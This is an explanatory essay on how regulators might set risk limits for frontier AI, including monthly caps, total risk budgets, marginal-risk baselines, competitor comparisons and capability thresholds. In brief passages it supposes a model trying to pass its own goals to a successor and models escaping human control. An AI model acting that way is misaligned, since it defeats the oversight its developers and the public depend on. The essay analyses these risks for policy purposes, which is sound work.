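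A check before the danger rises is also useful. Operators that rely on flight abort must set limits that keep a vehicle from entering a period of materially greater danger to the public if a critical measurement is outside its expected range. A comparable rule for AI would bar a company from starting the next stage of training while its monitoring was giving abnormal results, and would not require an estimate of the yearly risk.

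### Should the line stay fixed?

The simplest argument for holding AI to the same risk limit as a chemical plant is that a death counts the same whatever its cause or date. If regulators tolerate a much higher risk of death from AI than from chemicals, money spent on making AI safer will probably save more lives than the same money spent on chemical plants. Koessler and colleagues list allocating safety resources consistently as an advantage of risk thresholds. On dates, ONR expects nuclear operators to protect future generations as effectively as the present one.

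A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk, as long as the limit does not rise with the hazard. A company that has spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the limit was too strict. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds help prevent this kind of motivated reasoning and help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates.

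But even if all deaths count equally, it doesn't follow that all activities should have the same limit, because a limit also reflects what people get in return for the risk. ONR describes tolerability as society's willingness to live with a risk to secure certain benefits, and Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly weigh benefits against harm when they set acceptable levels. This is one reason limits already differ so much. According to Behrens and Özcan, the French limit on core damage is ten times stricter than the American one, though nobody thinks French lives are worth more than American lives.

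The premise doesn't support every industrial line either. A line with a slope of −2 gives extra weight to deaths that occur together, so someone who counts every death equally should reject it. And if a death in 2031 is as bad as one in 2027, it shouldn't matter which year the hazard occurs in, so the natural limit is on the total over time. Reversing the order of the three years in the quadrupling trajectory leaves its total unchanged.

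A more practical objection is that industrial limits describe mature plants with clear boundaries. HSE took its figure from a real group of installations after they had been improved, and ONR says that the framework behind its own limits was based on actual industrial information. These limits partly reflect what well-run plants can achieve, and there is no comparable record to show what a well-run AI company can achieve. The US launch rules require an operator's analysis to be statistically valid and its results to be consistent with, or more conservative than, the evidence from previous mishaps and tests. No current estimate of catastrophic AI risk could meet that standard.

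Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. Behrens and Özcan say that no other sector shares all of advanced AI's key features, although the four industries they studied can also harm the public. Koessler and colleagues add that AI's risks are harder to estimate because it is a general-purpose technology, and that a numerical limit encourages companies to produce artificially low estimates. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

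Behrens and Özcan answer that waiting for AI to mature may mean waiting for a disaster. They note that several dangerous industries adopted limits late, often after an accident that caught the public's attention. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dam failures that decade, including the Teton Dam's in 1976. They want AI regulation to follow the general approach used in these industries, in which a government agency sets the acceptable level of risk, the developer has to show that its product meets it, and outside inspectors check.

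This is a good answer to the claim that AI shouldn't have limits yet, but it does not justify applying a chemical plant's numerical limit to AI. The requirements that transfer best are to state the unit, state the period and put the burden of proof on the operator, and none of these depends on the point HSE chose.

ONR tells its inspectors that if a hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, they may concentrate primarily on what could go wrong and how bad it would be, and less on the calculated frequency. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and then rely on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions, because a company can test what a model can do more reliably than it can estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

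A regulator can keep a limit fixed and still allow some plants above it to operate. Some old nuclear plants exceed ONR's limits because they were built to earlier standards or have deteriorated. Under ONR's draft, such a plant should continue operating only if its operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should also ask for a clear plan to reduce the risk as quickly as is reasonably practicable, and otherwise consider shutting the plant or restricting what it does. An AI company above a limit could make the same kind of case if it had a credible plan for lowering the hazard, but this would be much harder if it planned to build a more dangerous model every few months.

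## Limits per month, in total, against a baseline and by capability

A regulator could write a risk limit specifically for AI instead of borrowing one from reactors or rockets. The limit could take four main forms. A monthly cap limits the risk a company creates each month, and a total budget limits the risk over the whole period of development. A marginal limit restricts how much risk each new model may add to a baseline. A capability threshold requires safeguards or a halt once a model can do certain things.

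The same plan can meet some of these limits and exceed others. Suppose a company launches twelve models over two years, one every two months, and each launch carries a one-off hazard of 0.4%. These figures and the limits in the table are invented.

| Limit | The company's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in any month | 0.4% in a launch month, otherwise nothing | Passes |
| 3% in total | 4.8% | Fails at the eighth launch |
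| 0.5% added by any one model | 0.4% | Passes |
| A set level of capability | The tenth model exceeds it | Fails at the tenth launch |

### One percent a month

The monthly cap on risk comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, where it is the last of four options for slowing American AI development. The other three control speed: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate AI research. The cap controls risk directly, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would be the best of the four if a government could run it well.

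The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company that an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk the company poses over a stated future period, since judging it after a catastrophe would be too late. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

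An average gives pessimistic assessors a lot of influence. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is 1.2% and the company fails, although two of the three think it is well within the limit. With the median, 0.5%, it would pass.

The 1% is an example, which the AI Futures Project derives from a total risk of 40% and three companies. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6) = 0.511, or 0.170 per company. At 1% a month, a company uses that up in about 17 months. The post doesn't state how many months the calculation covers, and the answer depends heavily on this:

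| Months of development | Monthly risk per company that gives 40% in total | Total risk if each company runs at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 18 | 0.94% | 42% |
| 24 | 0.71% | 52% |
| 30 | 0.57% | 60% |

So "roughly 1%" is right if development takes the 18 months that the AI Futures Project assumes at full speed. But the cap is meant to slow development when it is dangerous. If that added a year, the monthly figure would have to be nearly halved to keep the total at 40%.

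The 1% is also an average. The AI Futures Project expects less risk early on and more later, so it would set a higher maximum for any single month. Suppose a company's hazard is 0.3% a month for 15 months and 4.5% a month for the last three. The average is exactly 1%, but the monthly maximum would have to be at least 4.5% to allow this plan. That maximum would also allow a company to run at 4.5% in all 18 months. If all three companies did so, the total risk would be over 91% instead of 42%.

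The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold of 1% a month enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. One percent a month is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, 14,000 times the aviation figure. Part of that gap arises because the aviation limit applies to each aircraft, while the AI threshold applies to a whole company. If 10,000 airliners are in the air at any moment and each is at the limit, the fleet has a catastrophic failure about once every 11 years. An AI company at 1% a month would have its catastrophe after about eight years on average. The rates are similar, but an air crash kills at most a few hundred people, whereas the AI catastrophe is the permanent disempowerment of humanity and possibly its extinction.

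The AI Futures Project's 1% figure reflects what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead over China, given a 75% risk at full speed. The project does not claim that 1% is acceptable in the sense that a chemical plant's risk is. It would adjust the figure if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

A cap on risk has advantages over a cap on speed. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, slowing down helps a little, but withdrawing the model helps much more, and a risk cap gives the company a reason to withdraw it. A risk cap also gives the company a reason to choose a safer but less efficient way of building models, and lets it move quickly when there is good evidence that doing so is safe.

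The weaknesses, most of which the AI Futures Project lists itself, mainly concern the assessors. They have to be accurate, and today's outside assessments, including one by METR, don't give numerical risk estimates. If assessors disagreed as much as the outbreak forecasters in the earlier survey, where the middle half of the answers covered a factor of 200, one could put a company's risk at 0.01% a month and another at 2%. Companies would press for low estimates. A hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias because the estimates are matters of judgment. A rule about shares of computing power is harder to abuse in this way.

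Assessors would also need to agree on what counts as the catastrophe. "More than a billion people are dead" is clear, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. "The chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre" would happen early enough to be useful, but it is vaguer and harder to agree on.

Finally, the cap covers only near-term risk, so a company can meet it every month while neglecting safety research that would reduce risk two years later. The monthly estimate may also leave out harm that arises elsewhere, for example when a rival steals or copies the model.

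### A budget for the whole period

A monthly cap doesn't limit the number of months, so the total risk can keep growing. A single company that runs at 1% a month for ten years has a 70% chance of causing the catastrophe. A total budget instead caps the cumulative hazard, for example at 0.511 for a 40% risk or 0.105 for a 10% risk. Every month of operation and every new model uses up some of the budget.

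A company can get under a monthly limit by splitting a launch, but a total budget counts the full risk however the launch is divided. Suppose a launch carries a risk of 1.8% and the limit is 1% per calendar month. The company could launch to half of its customers on 31 January and to the other half on 1 February. Each month's total would be 0.9%, although the company took the whole 1.8% within two days. If the regulator instead limited the risk in any 30 consecutive days, the company would wait a month between the halves, and the delay would achieve nothing unless it made the second half safer.

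However, the budget has to be total. If a regulator allows 5% and renews the allowance every year, the risk over ten years is about 40%. A company could also set up a subsidiary to get a second allowance. One budget for the whole industry would prevent that, but if companies can draw on it freely, each has a reason to use it before its rivals do. Giving each company a fixed share removes that incentive but leaves nothing for a new company.

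It is harder to decide whether past risk should count once it has passed harmlessly. Suppose a company has a risk budget of 0.10 and has used 0.08 without a catastrophe. Its current model adds a hazard of 0.002 a month. Its next step carries a hazard of 0.03 but leads to a model that is almost perfectly safe. The step would exceed the budget, so the company can't take it. But the current model will use up the remaining 0.02 in ten months, and after 15 months it will have added as much hazard as the step would have. If the company would otherwise run the current model for years, taking the step is safer.

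If a regulator ignored past risk and judged each decision only by the risk ahead, the budget would not limit total risk, because a company could take a 0.08 risk, survive, and ask for another 0.10. A regulator can avoid much of this dilemma by deciding in advance what happens when the budget runs out. If the company has to switch off its current model, stopping ends the hazard. A model with open weights can't be switched off this way, so its release should count against the budget for the hazard of all the years in which people may use it.

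A total budget also lets a company use all of it in one month, which would leave no time to notice a problem and react. This is a good reason to have a monthly cap as well.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

The economist Gan studied a monthly ceiling on risk combined with a deadline. The combined hazard from three companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival country cannot overtake. The results show what follows from the scenario described earlier, with 18 months of development and a 75% risk at full speed, and are not forecasts.

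At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after about 13 months. To find out whether any policy could keep both promises, Gan starts from the final model:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, and it is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes 17.2 months.
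4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. The promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

Meeting that condition is not enough, because a company that devotes everything to safety research never builds the final model. Gan also describes a policy that works, in which the company freezes capability for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

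At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. This is not quite comparable with the 75% risk at full speed, which assumes the original productivity, at which the policy would leave only a 2% risk. Under the policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the services over five years. A regulator who was confident of the original productivity could instead choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which loses 4.1% of the five-year value and also leaves an 8% risk.

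These results depend heavily on early safety research remaining useful for later models. The policy normally needs productivity 1.2 times the theoretical minimum. This increases to 2.2 times if half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises, and to 2.9 times if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, because a year of research at the start then achieves relatively little.

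The remaining risk is low because the simulated hazard stays far below the ceiling in most months. The ceiling alone would allow a 77% risk, since thirty months at 0.0492 add up to a hazard of 1.48. A regulator who promised only the ceiling and the deadline would thus guarantee slightly less safety than the scenario has with no rules. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would limit the probability directly, although it would face the same shortage of time.

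A monthly ceiling can even increase the total risk. In the earlier case where a 12-month pause works best if it starts at month 9.2, that pause lowers the total risk from 75% to 27%. But the last months of development after that pause would exceed a ceiling of 0.15 a month. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy the ceiling, and the best of them leaves a total risk of 32%.

Gan also tested a ceiling under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, and its effect ranged from lowering the probability of catastrophe by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24. If safety research is weak, companies have to wait a very long time to stay under the ceiling, and the waiting itself is dangerous. In the main scenario, the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Requiring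 companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers reduced the risk under all ten sets, by 15 to 71 points. A regulator who knows little about safety research may therefore do better with minimum shares, even though they are a cruder rule.

### What a new model adds

AI companies that discuss acceptable risk often ask how much risk a model adds to some baseline, and most use neither a monthly cap nor a total budget. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the AI models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

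One reason to compare models is that catastrophes are rare, so it is easier to judge whether one model is more dangerous than another than to estimate how dangerous either is. Comparison is also useful in more ordinary settings. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding whether an AI system may replace an existing process when nobody can establish the right answers for either. Another reason is that a company's decision changes only the added risk. If a model adds no risk, withholding it deprives customers of its benefits without protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that a fixed historical standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

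The danger of a moving baseline is that total risk can keep rising while every new model meets the limit. In this invented series, the yearly risk of a disaster starts at 0.30%, and each new model adds 0.08 percentage points, which is under the limit of 0.10 points per model.

| Models released | Yearly risk | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | | |
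| 1 | 0.38% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.46% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.70% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.10% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 1.50% | 0.08 | 1.20 |

Every model passes, but the risk ends up five times as high. This takes two and a half years if one company releases a model every two months, and six months if five companies each do. A proportional limit is looser still. If each model may raise the risk by 10%, the first adds 0.03 points and the seventeenth adds 0.14, bringing the total to about five times the starting level.

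The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can also pass by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. If it released 30 models that each added 0.04 points, each would be far below the limit, but the total would be the same. The post suggests that a lone developer could instead be given a limit on how fast the added risk grows, but says the total rate would still rise with the number of developers. This is close to a monthly cap, and the risk it allows also adds up over time.

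Alaga and Chen focus mainly on the drifting baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. The second model in the table passes against a post-AI baseline, with 0.08 points, but fails against a pre-AI baseline, with 0.16.

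A rule based on a fixed pre-AI baseline can block a model without making anyone safer. After the fifteenth model, the total risk would be 1.20 points above the starting level, so the rule would block a sixteenth even if it added no risk. A company should still publish its risk against both baselines, because the fixed one shows how dangerous the world has become and the other shows what the company's own decision changes. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to lower the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. No single company can lower the total, however, if the danger comes from models that others have released.

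The baseline in a marginal comparison doesn't have to drift upwards. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators apply that strictly, the baseline can only stay level or fall. The total in the table can rise because of the allowance of 0.10 points. Setting the allowance at zero would prevent this in theory, but evaluators would still pass any increase too small for their tests to detect, and those increases can also add up.

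### When the baseline is a competitor

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, judge that reducing its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the reduction, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed something similar only in an extreme emergency. A later version, since replaced, extended this to cases where a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk.

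Meta's framework had a stricter definition of added risk. A model reached the critical level only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without that model. Once one model makes an attack possible, every later model that enables the same attack falls below this threshold.

The companies' argument is reasonable up to a point, since a terrorist who can already use an unprotected model gains little from a second one. But Williams and colleagues show that the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together.

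Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and 60 of them know about a competitor's unprotected model and can run it. If a company with an equally capable and better-known model removes its safeguards, the other 40 gain access too. The most dangerous capability available hasn't changed, but the number of would-be attackers who can use it has risen by two-thirds.

The argument is even weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users, and weakest for loss of control. If each of two companies runs a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so the second company adds nearly as much risk as the first.

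A company would also have to know its competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and it may not know its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had established whether they were necessary. Judging another company's model from its publications is harder, and competitive pressure gives a company a reason to assume its rival's safeguards are weak.

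Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all five owners liable. Similarly, it is a poor defense of the combined result of several AI companies' actions that no one company made a difference alone.

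### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A capability threshold avoids the moving baseline because it stays where the regulator sets it, whatever other companies release. The difficulty is deciding where to set it. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving it from a risk limit. A company or regulator first sets the limit, then models how AI capabilities could lead to harm, and then finds the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. On the conditional curve, this means picking a death toll and finding the level c at which the frequency reaches the limit. Evaluators then only have to test for c.

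The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues, for example, put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeed in the laboratory, 0.7% if 25% do, and 1.3% if 50% do. With a hypothetical limit of 0.5%, the threshold would be a 15% success rate, halfway between the first two rates.

Now suppose the forecasters are wrong by a factor of two:

| True risk compared with the forecasts | Success rate at which the risk reaches 0.5% |
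|---|---|
| Half as high | 37.5% |
| As forecast | 15% |
| Twice as high | Below 5% |

In the last row, the risk is already 0.6% at the lowest result the forecasters considered, so the threshold is below that result and the survey can't locate it. A factor of two is a small error in this field. The method also fails if the limit is below the risk that exists anyway. A limit of 0.1% would give no threshold here, and the stretched British line from the previous section is far lower than that. A limit on added risk avoids this problem, but the regulator then has to choose a baseline.

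How far an error moves the threshold depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. If the risk doubles every d points on a capability index, an error by a factor of k moves the threshold by

d × log₂ k

points. With a doubling every 5 points, a tenfold error moves it by 16.6 points. With a doubling every 20 points, the same error moves it by 66. So a steep curve makes it possible to place a threshold fairly well even with poor risk estimates. However, a steep curve also makes errors in the capability test more serious. If evaluators underestimate a model by 4 points, the risk is 74% higher than they think on the steep curve and only 15% higher on the shallow one.

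A regulator can respond to these errors with a safety margin. Suppose the risk doubles every 5 points, the central estimate reaches the limit at 60 points, and AI gains 2 points a month.

| Reason to act before 60 | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| The risk may be ten times the central estimate | 16.6 |
| The next test is three months away | 6 |
| Users may get more out of the model than testers did | 4 |

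If the regulator allows for all three, the threshold is 33.4 points instead of 60, and AI reaches it 13 months sooner. This is probably too cautious, since all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst together, but ignoring them would be a bigger mistake. The second margin also determines when to test next. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the 6-point margin lasts only six weeks, so a fixed timetable can easily fail. For example, a company that tested its models on AISI's Zero Energy range in July 2026 and planned to test again in January would have missed the change from no successes to complete success.

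Safeguards allow a second, higher threshold. If they reduce the risk tenfold, the central estimate with safeguards reaches the limit at 76.6 points. A rule could then allow a company to proceed freely below the first threshold, require the safeguards between the two, and require the company to stop at the second. Each threshold needs its own margin, and the second margin should be larger because that threshold also depends on how well the safeguards work.

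Koessler and colleagues accept that nobody can model every route from capability to harm, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Leaving out the other scenarios makes the threshold too high unless the analyst corrects for the missing risk. If the chosen scenarios account for only half of the risk, the true threshold on the steep curve is 5 points lower.

Capability thresholds may also be stricter than necessary. Koessler and colleagues think companies mostly ask whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and pay too little attention to how likely that is, given that attackers may lack access to the model or face good defences. Starting from a risk limit also helps companies set thresholds for biology and hacking at the same level of risk.

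### What companies and laws require today

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds without stating a risk limit behind them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and the first company tried one that September. SaferAI's review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

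The reviewers wanted each company to state the largest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity. The company would pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, include a safety margin, and commit to pausing if it could not meet the standard. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk.

Without a stated risk limit, nobody outside the company can check whether a threshold is in the right place. It is also hard to tell whether a company that changes a threshold has learned something or become more tolerant of risk. The reviewers found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Many companies also used phrases like "may consider", which left them free to decide later whether to pause.

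The law increasingly relies on these documents. The EU's AI Act first filters general-purpose models by the computation used in training, treating those above 10²⁵ operations as posing a possible systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues think computation should be used this way, as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but a very rough guide to danger. Developers of these models can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Williams and colleagues note that the Code seems to let companies compare their security measures with openly available models, but is less clear on whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

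California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. A law like this encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. If a developer promised to stop at 33.4 points on a named index and went on to 40, the violation would be easier to prove than if it had only promised to act "as appropriate". A regulator who wants precise thresholds will probably have to require them directly.
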